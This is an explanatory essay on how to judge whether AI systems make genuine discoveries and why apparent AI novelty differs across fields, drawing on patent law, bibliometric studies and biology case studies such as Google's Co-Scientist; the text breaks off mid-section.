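# Whether AI produces more new results in some fields than in others, and how to tell a discovery from something that only looks like one

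## What it means for a result to be new, true and the AI's own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of the work of research, such as predicting the shapes of molecules, writing and testing programs, looking for proofs, suggesting hypotheses and drafting papers. Companies, laboratories and newspapers credit some of these systems with making discoveries of their own, more often in some fields than in others. Many people have the impression that AI makes discoveries in biology but seldom in software or art.

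That impression could come from the fields themselves, from the tools in use in each field, or from the people who judge the results. The fields differ in how much it costs to check an answer. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a check costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, and that systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress there on problems open for decades. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it settles only part of the question. Taken alone, this difference should put mathematics and software ahead of biology, the reverse of the common impression. So either the impression is wrong or another factor outweighs this one.

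Differences in tools might explain why AI seems to produce more new results in some fields than in others. Biologists have had specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, while programmers and artists mostly work with general-purpose models. Differences in who judges the results might also play a part. Most readers of a news story about a bacterial enzyme are outsiders who have done no research in the field and cannot know what biologists had already found, whereas nearly everyone has a view about a picture. AI-made art and music have won awards, but *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, considered such work too subjective to convince most people of a machine's intelligence and turned to scientific discovery instead.

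### Four questions in one announcement

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, credited a team of AI agents with a discovery about a known enzyme. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) recounts how critics disputed all at once whether the result was new, whether it was important and who deserved credit for it. Such arguments make no progress unless people take the questions one at a time.

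Novelty means only that nobody had known or made the thing before. Prior art is earlier work, published or not, that already contains the result or most of it. People search for prior art directly, and they also estimate novelty by asking experts or by using a novelty metric, a formula based on a paper's text or citations. Some use an LLM judge, a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text) that rates ideas in place of a human expert.

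In mathematics and software, researchers can often test whether a result is true with an automatic checker, a program such as a proof checker or test suite that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer. Biologists need experimental validation, a laboratory test of whether a predicted effect occurs or a designed molecule works. Most paintings cannot be judged true or false.

How much of it did the AI do? This is the question of attribution, and the answer is a matter of degree.

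To merit a science Nobel, a discovery should be useful, have impact and open a door to further understanding, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, told Scientific American. How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its importance. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports the mathematician's warning that many of the easier problems left by Paul Erdős were never seriously studied, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody worked on it.

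A result can be new, true, important or the AI's own without being any of the other three. In an invented example, a biologist and an AI agent study a soil bacterium. The biologist has a hunch that one gene tints the colonies faintly blue, and the agent writes it up. The claim is new, but it is false and wouldn't matter if it were true. Next the biologist dictates the fact that the bacterium grows slightly more slowly at 12 degrees than at 14. This is true, but it is unimportant and already in an old student thesis. The agent, left to run over a weekend, then picks a gene on its own and reports that it affects the culture's smell. The work is all the agent's, but the claim is false, trivial and already in a forgotten paper. Finally, the biologist has the agent restate a long-refuted claim that the bacterium makes a cure for drug-resistant infections. The claim is important because much would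 depend on it if it were true, but it is old, false and the biologist's own.

A discovery, strictly speaking, is a result that is new to the record of knowledge, true, and more than a routine consequence of what people already knew. The definition doesn't depend on importance or attribution, so it includes small discoveries and those a person made with a great deal of help. Mathematicians already work in roughly this way. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs, lists correctness, novelty and significance as separate standards, alongside clear presentation and responsibility for verification.

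### New to its maker and new in history

"New" has two senses, and the usual way of separating them comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. The idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, however many others had it before, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so it is not historically new, but the girl still deserves credit for imagination.

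Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. Likewise, an AI deserves less credit when a researcher types most of an idea into the prompt and the AI supplies the rest.

A result counts as a discovery only if nobody had found it before. Someone who wants to know what a system is capable of may care more about whether the result was new to the system, which is why researchers have long tested programs on old results. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) mentions STAHLp, a program that modelled the discovery of oxygen. It is hard to show that an idea was new to an LLM, because the training text is so large that it may well have included the idea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on the mathematics written before a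 certain date, then comparing its discoveries with what people went on to find.

Novelty in history also has a weakness, as Boden's phrase "so far as we know" indicates. Nobody can prove that an idea never occurred to anyone. A researcher can only report that a search of a certain breadth found no earlier instance, and that report is only as reliable as the search.

### Two tests from patent law

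Patent offices have procedures for deciding whether an invention is new and whether it is more than routine, and they treat these as separate questions. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, as reproduced by Open Casebook, an invention is new if it is not part of the state of the art, meaning everything available to the public before the filing date through writing, speech, use or any other route. This includes a conference talk but not a notebook in a locked drawer, although a historian of science would say that the notebook's owner knew first.

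An invention can pass that test and still fail for being obvious. In Europe this is called lacking an "inventive step", and under *Chapter VII* of the European Patent Office's guidelines, examiners consider it only if the invention is novel. US examiners refuse a patent if the invention as a whole, despite its differences from the prior art, would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, according to the US patent office's manual for examiners, *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024). The examiner works out what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. Evidence of an unexpected result, a long-unmet need or other people's failures can then count in the inventor's favour.

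The EPO's *Chapter 3* on patentability explains that an examiner may combine several earlier sources when assessing inventive step, but not when assessing novelty. The purpose is to keep exclusive rights from hindering normal, routine development. The American manual follows the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *KSR v. Teleflex*, under which a combination of familiar elements by known methods is probably obvious if it yields only predictable results.

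Much of this carries over to AI. The standard is that of a skilled practitioner, not of the public or anyone else outside the field. Patentability doesn't depend on how the inventor arrived at the invention, so a result from a blind search through a million candidates is treated the same as one from a flash of insight. The level of ordinary skill can also change. The USPTO includes the sophistication of the technology among the factors that determine it, so as AI tools become standard in a field, a result that once needed ingenuity may come to count as routine. However, neither test establishes that a scientific claim is true.

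### Facts, methods, combinations and questions

Results also differ in what is new about them. Some establish a new fact. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and he received a Nobel prize 29 years later. Others provide a new method, which lets people do something they could not do before or could do only with more time or money. AlphaFold is a new method, regardless of how one judges any single structure it predicts.

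A result can also be new because it combines old ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite Claude Shannon, who founded information theory by joining probability theory to electrical engineering. They think LLMs can make such connections between distant literatures, but they doubt that a model trained on published work would have stood by Shechtman's pattern against the consensus in that work. Boden thinks combining ideas is easy for a computer, which can pair them endlessly, but finding pairs with an intelligible link that people value is hard. She distinguishes combination from exploration, which finds what an existing style of thought already allows, and from transformation, which changes the style so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible.

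The last kind is a new question. *Artificial intelligence for science* distinguishes solving a problem that someone has already posed from working out which problem to pose, and it counts AlphaFold as an example of the first. Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing a problem is categorically different from solving one because it takes judgement about significance, feasibility and what a field needs.

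Some of the unevenness between fields may come from what counts as new. Biology has a vast amount of material that nobody has looked at closely, including millions of DNA sequences, and a system that examines enough of it will very likely find a fact that nobody has described. A program written to order is also new, in that nobody had written exactly that program, but a programmer would call it routine and no newspaper would call it a discovery. In art, nearly every work is a new combination. A count of new facts will put biology far ahead, but a count of new methods could easily give a different result.

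### The tools, and how much of the work they do

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) sorts research AI by its role in the work and warns that the categories overlap. The specialised predictor is the oldest kind still in wide use. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. It does only this task, and a person chooses the protein and decides what to do with the result.

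LLM assistants such as ChatGPT can do a far wider range of tasks, including summarising literature, analysing data, writing code and proposing ideas, but they act on request. An agent is an LLM that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, code and databases. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, both built for science, use several agents, some to propose hypotheses and others to criticise them. Sakana's AI Scientist takes an idea through computational experiments to a finished manuscript. A few systems also control laboratory robots. ChemAgents, for example, plans chemical experiments, runs them on automated equipment and revises its plans based on the measurements.

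Another family of programs pairs an LLM with a scoring program written by a person. The LLM produces a batch of candidate solutions, usually as computer code, the scorer rates each one, and the best go back to the LLM as material for the next batch. This loop may run many thousands of times. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, work this way and have produced new results in mathematics and computing. In 2004, Boden described an earlier version of the method, in which programs made random changes to their own rules and built the next generation from the best results. People could state the criteria for a good molecule clearly enough for a program to apply them, but a person had to pick the best images in every generation because nobody could write down what made a picture good.

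These tools differ greatly in how much they leave people to do, and a few works try to measure the difference. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) sets out five levels, L0 to L4, based on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to accept the result. It places Co-Scientist and the AI Scientist at L2, where the AI does substantial parts of the research, as long as people still have to assess whether the output is valid, new and usable.

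*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI discovery, divides the human contribution into guidance, verification and generation. Guidance steers the AI towards areas where new and valid results are more common, and can let it reach ideas it would otherwise never have generated. Verification makes valid results more likely to be accepted. Generation consists of the candidate results that people add themselves. *NOVA* measures the overall effect as the expected number of discoveries by people and AI together divided by the expected number by the AI alone. If a joint team can expect six discoveries and the AI alone two, the ratio is three. An announcement that gives only the joint result omits the denominator, which is the number expected from the AI alone.

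Few results in the natural sciences would count as the AI's own under a strict standard. *Mathematics* (2025), an essay on AI in mathematics, describes a test for AI-guided discovery with three conditions: no human intervention in choosing the data, the literature or the algorithm; a statement that means something to a human expert; and a conjecture of some significance to the scientific community. Bisht and colleagues looked at well-known cases in the natural sciences, including Robin's drug candidate for an eye disease and the millions of crystal structures that other systems have proposed. In each case, people had specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success, so each would fail the first condition. Bisht and colleagues do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a proof within seconds.

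Incentives make the record even less reliable. A company has reason to play up what its system did. But *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* warns that researchers, particularly those early in their careers, may stop disclosing substantial AI help if they expect to get less credit for the work.

Official bodies mostly avoid measuring the AI's share of the work. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who developed AlphaFold, and Scientific American points out that it rewarded the science behind the system, not discoveries the system made. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) treats every AI system as a tool and allows only natural persons as inventors, however much of the work the system did.

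## What publication records show about AI use and novelty across scientific fields

Companies choose which discoveries to announce, so their announcements are a poor basis for comparing fields. Publication databases are better because they hold tens of millions of papers, including those that get no attention outside their field. Several research groups have used these databases to compare papers that involve AI with papers that don't, field by field. Experts couldn't read that many papers, so the groups use formulas to score novelty, and their results depend on how well those formulas measure it.

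### Novelty in a reference list

The best-known citation metric, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues published in 2013, treats a paper as a combination of the journals in its reference list. For each pair of journals, the analyst counts how many papers cite both. Shuffling the citations between papers many times over then shows how many would cite both by chance. The score for the pair is

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

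where the standard deviation measures how much the chance count varies from one shuffle to the next. Suppose that 3 papers cite a certain pair of journals together, while the shuffled records average 20 with a standard deviation of 5. Then z = (3 − 20) / 5 = −3.4. Researchers combine these two journals far less often than chance would, so a paper that cites both has made an unusual combination. If 60 papers had cited the pair, z would be +8 and the combination would be conventional. A paper that cites 30 different journals contains 435 pairs, and analysts usually score it by its most unusual pairs, not its average one.

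In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) used a later variant of this metric, which is quicker to compute, to compare about 698,000 AI papers from 2004 to 2024 with 430,000 other papers. About 22% of the AI papers fell in the most novel tenth of their field, compared with just under 10% of the others. After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, they found a gap of 16.1 percentage points.

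Ding and colleagues concede that much of that gap may come from the way the metric works. A cell biologist who runs an image-recognition program on microscope slides will cite both computer science and cell biology, so the paper will score as unusual even if the result is routine. Their breakdown supports this explanation. The gap was widest, at 19.1 points, for papers that applied an existing AI model to a problem in another field, but those papers were only 2.3 points more likely than non-AI papers to introduce a phrase that later authors used. Papers that modified a model to suit the problem were 10.2 points more likely to do so.

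An unusual reference list is also a poor sign of a breakthrough. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared how atypical each work's references were with how disruptive the work was, across 49 million works. A work is disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Works with more atypical references were less disruptive in every field and period, and even between versions of the same paper. A high disruption score doesn't make a paper a discovery either, since the formula doesn't measure whether the result is true or already known.

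### Surveys of 80 and 170 fields

In *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a working paper for the European Commission, Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025) sampled about 3 million papers from 80 fields, published between 2000 and 2022. About 35% were AI papers. The researchers measured novelty by the wording of titles and abstracts instead of by citations. They checked whether a paper introduced a new word, phrase or pairing that later papers reused, and how much its text differed from earlier work.

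AI papers scored higher than other papers on every measure, mostly by modest margins. Their odds of introducing a new word were about 8% higher, and their odds of introducing a new pairing of phrases were about 22% higher. If one in five non-AI papers introduced such a pairing, 22% higher odds would mean that a little under one in four AI papers did. AI papers also received about 3% more citations, and their odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 40% higher.

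The results behind these averages varied widely by field. In research on cancer imaging, blood cancer and drug targets, AI papers were more novel and more cited than other papers. In human genetics and the study of protein families, they were cited more but were hardly more novel. In project estimation, which forecasts the time and resources a project will need, they matched or trailed other papers. The first five fields are all broadly biological, so discipline alone doesn't predict whether AI papers will be more novel.

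Bianchini and colleagues suggest that the difference between fields depends on how "rough" each field is. They use the citation metric to define roughness as the average atypicality of the references in a field's papers. In a rough field, ideas sit in separate clusters that researchers seldom connect. Cancer imaging, for instance, draws on medical imaging, molecular biology and data analysis. In a smooth field, most papers extend a familiar line of work. AI papers' lead in new words, phrases and pairings grew with roughness and was small or absent in the smoother half of the fields. Citations showed no such consistent pattern. The distance between a paper's text and earlier work showed the opposite pattern, possibly because authors describe unfamiliar results in familiar language.

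Separate evidence agrees with the roughness result. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) followed authors in 26 fields as they used AI more in their writing. Their papers became more disruptive in all 26 fields, and the increase was larger in fields that cite a wider range of work. However, the analysis counted citations over only 18 months, a short time for judging whether a paper has displaced earlier work.

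Bianchini and the same three co-authors published a much larger study, *AI in science: When and where it makes a difference*, in the journal *Research Policy* in 2026. It covers more than 170 fields and 80 million papers from 2005 to 2023. AI papers were again more novel and more cited on average, and the novelty gain was again larger in rough fields. The effects were stronger with transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, and with LLMs themselves. The novelty gain also grew as AI spread within a field.

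One reading is that scientists get better at using AI as their colleagues adopt it and share data, code and experience. Another is that AI papers look new because they use the vocabulary of computer science, whatever they found. *Oil & Water?* (2024), which also drew on about 80 million papers, found that as AI spreads through a field, the field's AI papers become more like AI papers in computer science and less like other papers in the field. The new words in the 80-field study included DeepDTA and ClassyFire, the names of two programs, so a paper could score for novelty by naming a piece of software. Wide adoption is also not enough to produce a gain. AI papers made up 42% of the sample in project estimation and 4% in human genetics, and neither field gained much novelty.

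The labels on the papers are another weak point. The 80-field study counted a paper as AI if the OpenAlex database had tagged it with artificial intelligence, machine learning or any of more than 400 narrower topics. By that rule, every paper on body shape or synthetic aperture radar was an AI paper, probably because the database files both subjects under AI. Such fields have no non-AI papers for comparison. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) were more careful in *When AI Meets Science*, their survey of 227 million works, and separated papers that use AI as a research method from papers that only mention it.

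### More novel papers in a narrower science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI narrows the range of things that scientists study, even if AI papers are more novel on average. Their *Nature* paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, checked it against experts' labels, and identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

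Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it went on to lead a project 1.37 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The median batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less than the median batch of other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

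The 4.63% is a gap between AI papers and other papers, not the amount by which science narrowed over time. AI papers were under 1% of the total, so they would have narrowed science as a whole by far less.

Papers can be more novel individually while covering a narrower range of topics as a group. In a hypothetical field with ten topics, three have large datasets. A hundred ordinary papers use the usual methods and are spread evenly over all ten topics. A hundred AI papers are each more novel because they bring in a method that nobody has tried on their topic, but they all deal with the three topics that have large datasets.

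Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI depended on how much data was available, and had almost nothing to do with a topic's popularity, past citations or priority among funders.

AI agents show a similar pattern when they propose research themselves. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) used an LLM to compare the agents' ideas with the papers the agents had started from. Only 10.5% of the ideas included a question absent from those papers, while 90.4% included a method absent from them. A method missing from the starting papers may be standard elsewhere, so the 90.4% is weak evidence of novelty. The test is equally lenient for questions, but the agents still produced few new ones.

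AI doesn't always draw researchers to crowded topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2 made predicted protein structures widely available, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. In this case, the AI supplied missing data rather than making better use of existing data. The paper also describes a model in which AI of limited power makes familiar research easier, so scientists do more of it, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them towards more novel work. If that is right, the narrowing in the older data may not continue.

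### Why biology might gain more than physics

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, explain the differences between fields by breaking research into four stages. A team finds a question, then an idea that might answer it, then a specific design to try, and finally tests the design. The team's overall productivity is the product of its productivity at each stage:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

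Here α stands for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for tests. Because the terms multiply, a team that is very bad at one stage will produce little no matter how good it is at the others.

AI helps by searching through more possibilities than people can examine. Twenty ideas can be combined in 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, ways, counting each idea on its own. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain indispensable for now at the idea stage, when researchers decide which combinations deserve attention. They see more promise for AI at the design stage, and give the example of a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If each molecule has a one in 10,000 chance of working, the team needs 10,000 tests on average to find one that does. An AI model that raised the chance to one in 100 would cut the average to 100 tests.

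Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives three conditions for this kind of success. The problem must have too many possible solutions to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting a protein's structure meets all three. Choosing a research question usually fails the second, because nobody has a clear way to measure how good a question is.

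This argument helps with the puzzle that easy testing should favour mathematics and software over biology. When a test is quick and easy, a program can try all 10,000 candidates. In a laboratory, the project may be feasible only if a prediction rules out 9,900 of them first. Slow testing holds biology back, but it also makes a good prediction more valuable there.

Agrawal and colleagues contrast "data-rich" biology with "anomaly-sparse" physics. In their account, new questions come mainly from patterns in data and from anomalies, which are observations that an accepted theory can't explain. An AI system looking for new questions has less to find in a field with few anomalies, however much data the field has.

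The publication figures support the claim about data and search better than they support the contrast between the two disciplines. Hao and colleagues found that AI work is concentrated in areas with plentiful data. Drug-target research, which gained novelty in the 80-field study, meets all three of Hassabis's conditions. But human genetics also has plentiful data and gained little novelty.

There is little evidence about physics. The 80-field study doesn't single out any branch of physics as gaining or losing. The share of physics researchers using AI grew 362-fold between 1980 and 2025, the largest increase among the six disciplines that Hao and colleagues studied, although it started from almost nothing. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) reports that in Earth and space science, where researchers rely heavily on simulation, AI often matches or beats conventional scientific computing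 while using far fewer computing resources. Its results in engineering were mixed. Simulations can supply training data, so parts of physical science can meet Hassabis's conditions as well as biology can. But these results concern accuracy and computing resources, so they don't show whether AI leads to new findings.

### What the papers leave out

Most of the AI in these records is older machine learning. The methods Hao and colleagues found most often include neural networks for recognising images, as well as support vector machines and principal component analysis, two statistical techniques that long predate ChatGPT. ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* dates the start of the generative-AI period in their data to about 2022, the year the 80-field study ends. The figures therefore provide much evidence about scientists who trained a model on a dataset, but very little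 about agents that plan and carry out research.

Papers don't record much of the newer use of AI. OpenAI counted almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, according to Physics World. A scientist who gets an idea from one of those conversations may never mention it, and the paper will then count as research done without AI, which makes it harder to compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't.

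Scientists also choose whether to use AI. Bianchini, Mueller and Pelletier (2023) found that adopters tend to have a taste for exploration and to work at highly cited institutions, so they might have written more novel papers without it. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found that those who used AI published more and were cited more, but these scientists may still have differed in their willingness to take risks. The AlphaFold2 evidence is stronger here because proteins whose structures were already known provide a comparison group.

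The records are least complete in the fields where a comparison with biology matters most. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods themselves. Ding and colleagues included computer science but not preprints, the unreviewed papers in which much AI research first appears. Even complete coverage of papers would miss most software, which programmers release as code, and nearly all art. Researchers cannot calculate z for a faster sorting routine in a code library or for a painting, because neither has a reference list.

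## Biology: what AI systems have found and how it was tested

The evidence on agents that propose hypotheses or design molecules comes from individual projects instead of publication databases. Several of the best-documented projects are in biology, partly because developers chose to demonstrate their systems there. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Google says its system will also work for physics, but both teams presented only biological data, as Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out.

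### Many candidates, slow tests

Search programs in biology have an enormous number of candidates to look through. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) limited one search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which still left 78,200 possible drug-cancer pairs. The same drugs can be combined in threes in more than two billion ways. Designed proteins allow far more possibilities, since a chain of 100 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Nobody has examined more than a tiny fraction of these, so it is easy to find a new candidate but much harder to find one that works.

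AlphaFold was an early large-scale success. By 2022 its public database held predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every protein sequence then catalogued. Laboratories had determined about 200,000 structures by experiment over the previous half-century. Each prediction answers a question biologists had already posed, and they could test the method fairly by comparing its predictions with structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released. AlphaFold also reports its confidence in each part of a structure, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives this as one reason scientists value it. Nobody will check most of these predictions individually, so the evidence supports the method in general more than any single prediction.

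Researchers have no such answer key for whether a drug treats a disease. They usually test it on cells in a dish, then on animals or lab-grown tissue, and only then in patients. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may fail in a patient because too little of it reaches the tumour or because it damages other organs. Robots can run some early tests, but cells still need time to grow, as Google DeepMind notes. None of the projects described here took a drug candidate beyond laboratory cells and tissue.

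### How Co-Scientist arrives at a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is a set of agents that run on Google's Gemini models. A scientist starts by typing a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, such as which experiments the laboratory can do. The scientist can also attach papers and suggest ideas. By default, the system looks for hypotheses that fit the goal and are plausible, new, testable and safe.

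A generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and proposes a first batch of hypotheses. One of its techniques is to write out a debate between imaginary experts and keep the hypothesis that emerges.

A reflection agent then reviews the batch as a journal referee would. It first does a quick review without outside sources to discard ideas that are obviously flawed or familiar. It then searches the literature for evidence and for earlier versions of the same idea. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, checks each one separately, and judges whether any error is fatal or can be fixed. Gottweis and colleagues found that the search tools were very important for keeping out ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

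Next, a ranking agent runs a tournament using Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. The agent compares two at a time and picks a winner, whose rating rises while the loser's falls. In the standard Elo formula, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis with a lead of 200 points should win about 76% of the time. The highest-ranked hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, while the others get a single quick comparison.

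Other agents improve the results between rounds. One merges, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and another groups near-duplicates. A third looks for faults that keep coming up in the reviews and adds a warning about them to every agent's instructions.

On average across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings the longer the system ran. But an LLM decides every match between hypotheses, so the higher ratings show only that the system ranked its later hypotheses above its earlier ones, and are not evidence that the later ones are true. The novelty check can also miss earlier work behind a paywall, because Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, and it finds few records of experiments that failed.

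The scientist receives a ranked list at the end and decides what to test. In all three biological projects that Gottweis and colleagues present, experts guided the system and chose the experiments.

### Leukaemia drugs

In the first project, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read its 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five. The team exposed leukaemia cells to each drug at a range of doses. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the cells' survival. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked at very low doses in three of the four leukaemia cell lines but affected a line of non-leukaemia cells only at much higher doses.

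Each of the three drugs already had some laboratory evidence behind it, so these ideas were not new. Doctors had also tried binimetinib in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, with limited benefit. The new part of Co-Scientist's proposal was to give it to patients who had not yet had any treatment, which experiments on cell lines can't test.

The team then asked for candidates that nobody had proposed for this leukaemia and that had no laboratory evidence. This time experts gave the system no feedback while it worked, but they again picked which three compounds to test. Two, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. Other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated its own idea as moderately novel.

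The team measured how well KIRA6 worked by its IC50, the concentration that produces half of a drug's maximum effect. A lower figure means less of the drug is needed.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. However, HL-60 needed almost five times as much of the compound as the control cells, and MOLM-13 almost ten times as much. In both, a dose high enough to kill the leukaemia would probably harm healthy cells first, so the case for KIRA6 rests mainly on one cell line, KG-1a.

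Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the team tested seven in two cell lines. In MOLM-13, most of the combinations worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, some did, but in others the drugs interfered with each other.

Three successes out of five and one out of three are hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs that oncologists chose unaided would work in the same cells. The success rate was lower for the unfamiliar candidates than for the familiar ones, as one would expect. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution drift towards what people already know, while agents tuned for originality make more mistakes.

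### Liver fibrosis

The second project did compare the system with an expert. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University studies liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes (chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence) might contribute to the disease. People had therefore already chosen both the disease and the kind of mechanism. The team used a single prompt, according to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

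Co-Scientist recommended drugs against three targets: the HDAC family of enzymes, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. It also suggested what to measure. Peltz read the literature and picked two other targets for comparison.

The team tested all five on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells, after adding a protein that triggers scarring. The drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't reduce the scarring. The DNMT1 drug also failed and was toxic. But vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, reduced scarring without poisoning the tissue, as did all three BRD4 drugs. The treated organoids also had more working liver cells.

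Five targets are too few to tell whether Co-Scientist did better, even though two of its three targets worked and neither of the other two did. If exactly two of the five were bound to work and three were assigned to Co-Scientist at random, it would get both good targets 30% of the time.

The most quoted result is that vorinostat cut the effects of the scarring trigger by 91%. This refers to changes in how DNA is packaged near particular genes, not to the amount of scar tissue. By the same measure, three compounds the laboratory already knew to work cut the changes by 84%, 94% and 100%, so vorinostat did about as well as these. The BRD4 drug cut them by only 43%.

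Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis. In the New Scientist article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the drugs were already known to act against fibrosis. Guan and colleagues themselves cite a study in which vorinostat reduced fibrosis in rodents, which supports his objection for that drug. The organoid experiment is still useful because it adds results from human tissue with several cell types to evidence that came largely from rodents.

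### A match with an unpublished answer

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns a question that scientists had already answered. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs). These are stretches of DNA that sit in a bacterium's chromosome and can move to other bacteria, sometimes taking genes for antibiotic resistance with them. To move, they exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a capsid, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid but has to take a tail from a phage.

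Phage tails usually fit only one species of bacterium, or even one strain, but the team had found the same cf-PICI in seven species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, explain how it spreads. Infected bacteria release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, these capsids pick up spare tails from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

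To establish this, the researchers deleted genes one at a time to see which parts came from the phage and which from the cf-PICI. They used an electron microscope to confirm that the released capsids had no tails. Then they mixed capsids from one species, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, with loose phage tails from another, *E. coli*, and tested which bacteria received the DNA.

Before publishing any of this, the researchers gave Co-Scientist their research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*. Two days later, the system returned five ranked hypotheses. The first matched the team's answer, that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to reach more species. Penadés wondered whether someone had broken into his computer, so he emailed Google to check. Google confirmed that the system had not seen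 the result.

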